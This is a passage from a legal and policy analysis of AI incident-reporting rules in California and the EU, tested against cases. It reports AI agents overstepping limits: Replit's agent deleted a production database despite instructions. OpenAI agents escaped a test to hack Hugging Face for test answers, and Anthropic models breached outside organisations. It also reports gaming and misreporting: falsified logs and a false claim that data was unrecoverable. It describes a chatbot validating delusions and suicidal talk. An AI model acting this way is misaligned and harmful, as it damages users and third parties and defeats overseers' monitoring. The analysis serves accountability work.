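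Legislators could have used a broader definition. The version of the RAISE Act that New York passed in 2025 covered events such as the theft of model weights or a critical failure of safety controls, even if nobody was hurt, as long as they provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, used similar language, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

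High thresholds also exclude harm that is spread over many events. If 20 autonomous cyberattacks each caused $900 million of damage and no injuries, none would be reportable as a materialised catastrophic risk, even though the damage would total $18 billion. Deaths among chatbot users are also spread over many events. The EU's much lower harm threshold avoids part of this problem but leads to more reports.

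The argument that reporting is too burdensome is much stronger for chatbot harm than for escaped models. Going by OpenAI's own estimate, a separate state report on each ChatGPT user who shows signs of suicidal planning could mean over a million reports a week. Yearly counts, despite their faults, suit that problem better. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An emergency office can read a few dozen reports a year. So there is a good case for making such escapes reportable even when nobody gets hurt, and the added burden looks modest.

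OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's information. The word "could" would bring in near misses. But the definition covers only threats to third parties, so it would leave out a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without threatening anyone outside the company. An amendment would also need to require developers to report these incidents as well as monitor for them.

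In November, a state report commissioned by Newsom recommended expanding incident reporting and creating new powers to order the shutdown of dangerous models. Neither change is law yet. The Legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, because SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES widen it and the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover it.

### Federal standards and federal pre-emption

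Under SB 53, a developer can declare that it will follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's if Cal OES has designated that standard. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom for closer alignment with federal rules of this kind in an open letter the month before he signed the bill.

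The federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident information even though its reporting duty remains law. But a developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. Since a guidance document can qualify as the standard, voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that opts in.

Illinois has a similar procedure but accepts only federal standards that also require independent audits of large developers. Its statute requires the state's emergency management agency to designate "one or more" qualifying documents, which the agency cannot do if none exists.

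Federal pre-emption would override the state laws whether or not the states agreed. Congress has considered it repeatedly. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing his advisers to draft legislation that would pre-empt state laws that conflict with federal policy.

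That order asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose or report information. An Assembly committee raised the same free speech concern about SB 243. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would face the objection that Congress never gave the commission power over AI models.

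An executive order alone can't repeal a state law. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, Mission Local reported. OpenAI was then calling on Congress to pass mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. In November, Newsom was still criticising the federal government for leaving oversight to the companies.

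The December order told the drafters not to propose pre-empting state laws on child safety. An exception like that would probably protect Adam's Law, whose main duties concern children. It is less certain to protect SB 243, because that law's referral count includes adults. It would not protect SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The exception also applied only to the proposed legislation, so it would not stop the Justice Department from challenging a child safety law in court. If Congress pre-empted the state frontier laws without creating a federal reporting duty, the main binding reporting duty left on the same companies would be the EU's.

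## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. Both duties start at a much lower level of harm than California's SB 53 does. One death or one hospital admission can be enough if the AI probably contributed to it.

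### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened, so a near miss doesn't qualify.

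Under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, an AI error causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. For example, if a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is injured, the error indirectly caused the injury even though the doctor made the decision. The Commission would exclude harm from uses that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

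Under the draft, serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital and a psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning. Damage to property must leave it unusable for its purpose and should exceed 5% of the purchase price, so a fault that wrecks a €4,000 delivery robot might qualify. The threshold is higher for fundamental rights, where the Commission would require reports only of significant interference on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity.

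### What providers of high-risk systems must do

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the deadline is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects that its system caused the death. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for serious incidents that also break EU law across several member states. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

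Deployers, the organisations that use the system, often learn of the harm before the provider. Suppose an ambulance service uses software to rank emergency calls, which is a high-risk use. The software gives a man with a heart attack a low priority, and he dies. The Commission's draft would give the ambulance service 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the ambulance service must take over the provider's duties, including filing the report.

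The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The Commission's examples include software updates, changes to log files and switching off monitoring tools. California's SB 1119 doesn't protect evidence of this kind.

The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. The Commission has also drafted a reporting template for Article 73. According to Olarte Moure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the template has five sections, beginning with administrative information, data on the system and data on the incident.

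Article 73 requires less reporting than the definition of a serious incident suggests, because providers that already report under equivalent EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The Commission's draft applies this exception to much of the energy, water, transport and banking sectors. Medical devices have a similar exception, so if an AI device kills a patient, the provider reports the death under the medical device rules.

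The draft guidance is also weak on harm that builds up gradually. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises it for assuming a single event, and gives the example of a cyberattack that a state-linked group split into many innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude. The same problem arises when a user's health declines over six months of conversation, since there may be no single conversation in which the system malfunctioned.

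### When Article 73 applies, and the missing guidance

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed the main high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, a provider could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk and that it therefore has nothing to report.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft almost two months late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft is unfinished, with dots in brackets where more examples should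 follow, including in the list of situations in which a deployer "should be considered unable to reach the provider".

### Why most companion chatbots fall outside Article 73

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. The AI Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, examinations and policing. High-risk systems also include AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Companionship is not a listed use, so an app that offers friendship is normally not high-risk, even if many of its users are suicidal. California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do, so it covers many products that Article 73 leaves out.

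A few companion products might be high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. A companion app that infers sadness from a user's voice might therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages would not be. A talking doll might also be high-risk if its AI performs a safety function and the doll needs outside approval.

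An app sold as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, and many medical devices with AI are high-risk. But a user's suicide would fall under the medical device exception, so Article 73 would not require a report. Article 73 also doesn't cover general assistants such as ChatGPT unless their providers intend them for one of the listed uses. For most chatbot users, the relevant reporting duty is therefore the one on the company that trained the model.

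### What providers of the largest models must do

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

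Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and to report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. Commitment 9 of the voluntary Code sets the deadlines and the contents of a report.

A company that signs the Code agrees to look for incidents rather than only wait for complaints. It must consider methods such as user feedback, dedicated reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and logging that protects users' privacy. It must also review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It must tell companies that build on its model, users and other third parties how to report incidents to it or to the authorities.

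Commitment 9 has nearly the same deadlines as Article 73, with an extra category for cybersecurity.

| Harm | Article 73 | Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
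| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category does not require an injury, so a signatory would have five days to report stolen weights to the AI Office, even in cases that SB 53 does not cover.

The deadlines in Commitment 9 run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. If a provider reads about a suicide on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that the dead user's app ran on its model, its report is due by 30 March. Article 73's deadlines run instead from when the provider learns of the incident itself. The Code also allows delays "in exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define the phrase.

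### What a report to the AI Office contains

The initial report has seven items:

1. the start and end dates of the incident
2. the harm, and the victim or group affected
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material available that shows the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

A full report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the provider's monitoring. The root cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the harm and the factors behind them, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed. California's referral counts contain none of this. The monitoring patterns can include data on near misses, but only those that seem connected with a serious incident, so a provider that had near misses but no serious incident would have nothing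 to file.

The provider reports what it knows and records what it doesn't know yet. Until the incident is resolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the provider judges that it has adopted measures to repair the harm where possible and to deal with the related systemic risk.

The provider must keep the information it gathers about an incident for at least five years. This duty does not cover every conversation on the service, so older messages may be gone before anyone opens an incident file. The drafters noted that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider hears of an incident. They also stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle with data breach notifications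 under EU privacy law, but leaves open whether it will hold in practice.

In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for these models. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal implies that the template lacks a field it would have expected, one that identifies a report as initial, intermediate or final. Providers may also put several similar incidents into one report. The number of reports the AI Office receives could therefore be well above or below the number of incidents.

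Commitment 9 does not list the number of people who use the model or the country where the harm occurred. Its text also does not limit reports to harm in the EU, so a signatory might have to report to the EU a death in California that it need not report to the state.

### Whether a user's suicide must be reported

Commitment 9 sets a separate deadline for reporting "a death of a person", and that wording does not exclude suicide or require more than one death. The provider must report a death if its model's involvement led to it directly or indirectly, or if the provider suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood".

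A user's death is not reportable just because they had used the model, since some users of any popular model will die by suicide even if it has no effect on them. A provider has no reason to suspect its model if a man used it only to translate emails, but it has much more reason if the model supplied a suicide method or discouraged him from talking to his wife.

Most cases would be less clear. Suppose the nineteen-year-old in the earlier examples has died, and the logs show that the model told her an endless sleep sounded peaceful and never mentioned a hotline. Her provider might reply that she had been ill for years and would have died anyway. Nobody can disprove that from one conversation. But the provider must report a reasonable suspicion, which is surely a lower standard than proof in court. I expect most readers of those logs would find the suspicion reasonable.

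The link with systemic risk is harder to establish. Article 55 is meant to control risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Code's signatories agree to interpret every commitment accordingly. If a despairing user died after a model agreed with her, the provider could argue that a much weaker model might have done the same, so her death has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier models.

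However, Commitment 9 sets no such condition for reporting a death. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on public health that can spread at scale. One model may supply thousands of apps, so a fault in how it answers suicidal users can reach all of them, and a single death may be the first sign of the fault. A provider with a reasonable suspicion probably must report, but the opposing argument is credible, and neither the AI Office nor a court appears to have settled the question.

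A psychiatric hospital admission raises the same questions, but the deadline is 15 days. If the man with delusions in the earlier example is hospitalized with psychosis, the harm is serious under the Commission's draft guidance, which covers only Article 73 but interprets the same definition. Unlike SB 243, the EU duty could cover him if the company learned of his admission and suspected that its model had made him worse. The company may not learn of it, because patients rarely send their discharge papers to AI companies.

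### From a companion app to the AI Office

Suppose the young woman lived in Lyon and used an app that a small French firm had built on an American company's model. Three weeks after her death, her mother unlocks the phone, reads the conversations and writes to the firm.

The firm has no duty to report under Article 73, because its app is not high-risk, or under Article 55, because it didn't train the model. Commitment 9 obliges the American company to tell the firm about its reporting channels, but the firm doesn't have to use them unless a contract requires it. The firm may also fear a lawsuit or losing access to the model, so it could easily decide not to pass the information on.

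If the firm forwards the complaint, the American company may be unable to find her conversations in its own records and would then depend on what the firm sends. If the firm stays silent, the company might still read about the death in a newspaper, since signatories must review media reports, but the article may name only the app.

If the company suspects a causal link, it has 10 days to report from when it learns that its model was involved. If it decides there was no link, that decision would normally stay inside the company. Any report would go to the AI Office under the EU's confidentiality rules, and the mother may never learn that it exists.

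She can't easily force a report, because the AI Office's new complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate channel lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider, so the French firm could use it but the mother could not. An engineer at the American company who disagreed with a decision not to report could write to the AI Office anonymously through its whistleblower tool.

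Reporting takes fewer steps if one company makes both the model and the product. If she had used ChatGPT, OpenAI would have held her account and conversations, and would also have had the duty to report.

### Powers, fines and companies that did not sign

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate models under Article 92. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists model recalls among the Commission's powers.

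The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so until then the duty may not cover a companion app that runs on an older model.

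Companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must still obey Article 55, but they may demonstrate compliance by other suitable means. They have no fixed 10-day deadline for reporting after a death, but would have to persuade the AI Office that they had reported without undue delay. The Office would probably judge the delay against Commitment 9, but a non-signatory that reported on day 20 would not automatically have broken the law.

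### Incidents during testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Commitment 9 of the Code covers the "entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. A voluntary code can't extend the Act, so a signatory might have promised to report an event when the law doesn't require it to.

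Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether companies must report it when models break out of a test and attack outside systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably covers that attack. Herbosch and Bastians, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), think it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The exemption makes sense for a test that stays in the laboratory. It is harder to defend once a model has entered another company's servers, because the people affected there are not part of the test. The dispute does not affect ordinary chatbot users, who talk to models already on the market.

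### Reports and enforcement so far

The AI Office has received incident reports, but the Commission does not appear to have published how many. OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside companies before disclosing them publicly in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman confirmed an incident report from OpenAI about its agents' use of a German wiki, but would not say when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm in that case, so it was unclear which deadline applied.

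A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. The reports officials have publicly confirmed all concern AI agents, and none is known to concern a chatbot user's death or illness.

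The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. In one set, it asked leading providers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said the Commission had seen incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

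According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning in December to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, in which case the testing exemption might not apply. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

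## Which known incidents would these rules have captured?

Most of these laws took effect after the events that prompted them, so applying them to five documented events is partly hypothetical. The table below marks each hypothetical result. Only the two events from 2026 happened while a duty to report individual incidents was in force. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act since August 2025.

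### Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents later found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI on 26 August. Neither side disputes that he had discussed suicide with the chatbot many times.

The parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied causing his death. In its November 2025 reply to the complaint, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it.

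According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. The state seems to have learned of the case from the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said in September 2025 that he had spoken with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a suit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. That was almost certainly the Raines' suit.

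If SB 243 had applied, OpenAI would have had to count only the "referral notifications" Adam received, as part of a yearly total. He might have added more than 100 to the total if OpenAI counted every suggestion to seek help, or very few if it counted only pop-up windows. His conversations ran from late 2024 into 2025, so the notifications would have been split between two annual reports, and neither would have mentioned his death.

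The version of SB 243 that the Legislature dropped in September 2025 would have captured a little more. OpenAI would have had to count the times it detected suicidal ideation, which might have included many of the 377 flagged messages. OpenAI would also have had to count the times ChatGPT brought up suicide. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but a mention in reply to him would not count as bringing it up.

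Adam's Law would probably have required OpenAI to keep Adam Raine's conversations, but not to send them to anyone. One trigger for that duty is an emergency notice to a parent, which OpenAI could not have sent because ChatGPT had no linked parent accounts in April 2025. The other is knowledge of a child's death "based on the child user's conversations". OpenAI could have disputed that it had this knowledge, but only until the Raines sued in August, when it had to preserve the evidence anyway. Adam's parents could also have complained to the Attorney General.

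SB 53 would not have required a report, because one user's death after ordinary conversations fits none of its four kinds of critical safety incident. The model he used, GPT-4o, may not have been a frontier model under the law, since OpenAI probably trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations.

In the EU, Article 73 would not have applied either, because general conversation is not a high-risk use. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts chatbots in the limited-risk tier, where the main duty is to tell users they are dealing with AI. Article 55 is the only one of the five routes that would probably have produced an individual report. Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI would have had to report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. If it first learned this from the lawsuit, the report would have been due by 5 September 2025.

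That result depends on the AI Act covering incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death, and on the Code calling for a report on reasonable suspicion. OpenAI's argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts might succeed in court, but it would not easily remove the suspicion. The company could still argue that his death had nothing to do with systemic risk. The exercise is also hypothetical, because he died in California almost four months before the duty began, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

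### A woman with psychosis and no suicidal statements

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old American woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania. Her doctors admitted her to hospital and treated her with antipsychotics, and the delusions resolved. The delusions returned three months later, and she needed a second, shorter admission.

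The doctors read her chat logs, so this is stronger evidence than a newspaper account. They found that the chatbot had validated and encouraged her beliefs. But the logs cannot establish that it caused her illness, because she was also taking a prescription stimulant and had gone without sleep, and either can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse, she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and gone back to long sessions with chatbots.

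The company that ran the chatbot presumably had the same conversations on its servers but not the diagnosis. The hospital had both, but it was not required to report to an AI regulator.

The case report suggests that the 26-year-old woman never wrote about suicide or self-harm. If so, she would not be counted in an SB 243 total, though a stray mention of a crisis line might have been counted by accident. Adam's Law protects children, so its preservation duty would not cover her. A psychiatric admission might count as an injury under SB 53 in another context, but no theft, tampering or loss of control preceded hers.

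Article 55 could cover the patient's case, but only if the provider found out about it, because the Commission's draft guidance counts a hospital admission as "serious harm to a person's health". Signatories of the Code must consider research papers when looking for incidents, so a published case report could start the 15-day reporting period. A provider that read this report would know the patient's age and the outline of her delusion, but not her name, and might be unable to find her account. It could still report what it knew, or it could decide that the stimulant and lack of sleep fully explained the episode, which few outsiders could dispute.

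### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers write software by describing what they want. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission, it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

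Lemkin published screenshots as events unfolded, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion within days and promised technical changes. The deletion is therefore established, but Lemkin's further claims, such as that the agent had invented user records to cover up faults, rest mainly on his own account. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model generated that text after the event. The session's command history and Replit's server logs, which the company held, would have been better evidence.

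None of the five routes would have produced a report, even if all of them had been in force. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes productivity tools such as coding agents, so neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law would have applied. SB 53 binds companies that train frontier models, and Replit's agent relied largely on models that other companies had trained. Even if the company behind the underlying model had run the agent itself, SB 53 would have required a report only if there had been "death or bodily injury" after a loss of control, or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

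The EU's definition of a serious incident is more likely to cover the loss because it includes serious harm to property, but Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and writing ordinary business software is not one of the listed uses. Article 55 would have applied only if the provider of the underlying model regarded the loss as serious, which it might not have, since Lemkin got his data back. It is also doubtful that a database counts as "property". The Commission's draft test compares the damage with the purchase price, which suits a robot or a car much better than a table of business contacts that nobody bought.

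If the recovery had failed and Lemkin had lost a business worth $2 million, the answers under California's rules would be the same. The provider would have a harder decision under Article 55, but the link with systemic risk would be weak, because deleting a database does not require an advanced model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an isolated test environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. Stegmüller's account of the EU inquiry, *Hugging-Face-Hack*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI's technical report places it between 11 and 13 July.

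Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing on about 20 July and said so publicly the next day. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal analysis of the attack, calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems that were not yet available to the public.

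OpenAI admits that its agents did this, but what it should have noticed beforehand is disputed. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Outside investigators from the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the problem. Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The word "rogue" is also disputed. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who attributes the episode to faulty incentives on a task that OpenAI had set.

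OpenAI had the agents' activity logs and the messages they left for one another, and Hugging Face had traces of more than 17,000 automated actions on its own systems. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). METR found that agents had falsified parts of some of OpenAI's logs, so those logs need careful handling.

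That last finding matters under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical harm or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused neither. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with this wording in July, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Falsifying logs is a very direct example of subverting monitoring.

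The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI either. It covers tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and Arnold and Llerena point out that this test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. By contrast, KQED reported that in April a researcher had given an early Mythos model, made by Anthropic, the task of escaping from a closed-off computer system. Any deception in that test would be much more likely to qualify for the exception.

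Whether the incident had to be reported therefore depends on the condition "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, since the attack caused little financial loss and no injury, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases risk to some degree. The argument for reporting is that hundreds of agents carried out an unauthorised attack, some of them falsified the evidence, and SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks as one of the routes to catastrophe. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, but I would have advised filing.

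California's emergency office disagreed. Jonathan Snow told the Assembly on 10 August that the attack did not meet the threshold. Snow may still hold that view, but the findings METR published on 26 August weaken the case for treating the question as closed. If OpenAI was required to report the incident and discovered it on 20 July, its 15-day deadline was 4 August. If it found the falsified logs only later, it could argue for a later deadline.

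SB 243 and Adam's Law do not cover an attack by agents on a company. Article 73 doesn't apply either, because the agents were not a high-risk system and the article took effect only on 2 August. Under Article 55, the Code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", and an intrusion into another company's production systems easily fits that description.

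The obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for testing "prior to" a model's release on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Act does not apply while a model is being tested but does apply once it escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. The official's reading is sensible as policy, though it makes the duty depend on whom the model happens to reach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly.

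### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, AI agents reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It is unconfirmed whether they opened patients' records, what the portal's operators noticed, and when the responsible company connected the access with its model. Whether these rules would have captured the incident depends on those details.

SB 53 would not require a report merely because the agents gained access. Even if they opened a million health records, no report would be required if nobody was physically injured, because a privacy breach is neither "bodily injury" nor property damage on the required scale. Deception is again the only plausible ground for requiring a report. If the agents had concealed the access from their developer, the company would face the same argument about catastrophic risk that OpenAI faced over Hugging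 Face.

Under the EU's Code, the five-day deadline could apply if the provider was a signatory and the breach was serious. Seriousness would be easier to establish if the agents read health records than if they only visited a login page. The provider could object that the agents were under test and that the people affected live in Australia. The Code's text does not limit reports to harm in the EU, but the Commission official's reading depends on an effect on the EU market, and a breach of an Australian government portal would be hard to describe as one.

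Neither law requires a company to tell the country whose systems its agents have entered. A report under SB 53 normally goes to Cal OES, and one under Article 55 goes to the AI Office. Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme puts the duty to report on the organisation holding the personal information, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. A company could therefore meet every deadline in California and the EU without the Australian government learning of the intrusion.

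### Results under each law

In the table, H marks a hypothetical result, where the law was not in force or the event was outside its territory.

| Event | SB 243 | Adam's Law | SB 53 | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's death | H: hidden in the total | H: conversations probably kept, no report | H: no report | H: no report | H: probably an individual report |
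| Psychosis without suicidal statements | H: no report | H: no report | H: no report | H: no report | H: individual report, if the provider learns of it and suspects a link |
| Replit database deletion | H: no report | H: no report | H: no report | H: no report | H: probably no report |
| Hugging Face attack | No report | H: no report | No report according to Cal OES, but open to argument | H: no report | Individual report, if the Act covers models that escape a test |
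| Medicare portal | No report | H: no report | No report, unless deception showed enough extra risk | H: no report | Uncertain: depends on severity, the testing exemption and territory |
| Deciding words | "referral notification" | "child" | "bodily injury"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" | "high-risk" | "serious incidents"; "prior to" market release |

Article 73 would have captured none of these incidents, partly because of which incidents were chosen. It would capture a case in which an ambulance dispatch system sent help too late.

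### What companies told authorities in 2026

OpenAI quickly told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident. On 23 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission had received a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said OpenAI had informed them before it went public on 21 July. If OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it notified the Commission within about a day, well inside the Code's five-day limit. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, though in KQED's account it did not name them.

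Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It too had briefed the Commission before going public. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so up to three months may have passed between the earliest intrusion and the briefing. That gap includes the time taken to detect the intrusion as well as to report it, whereas the Code's reporting period starts only when a provider learns of its model's involvement.

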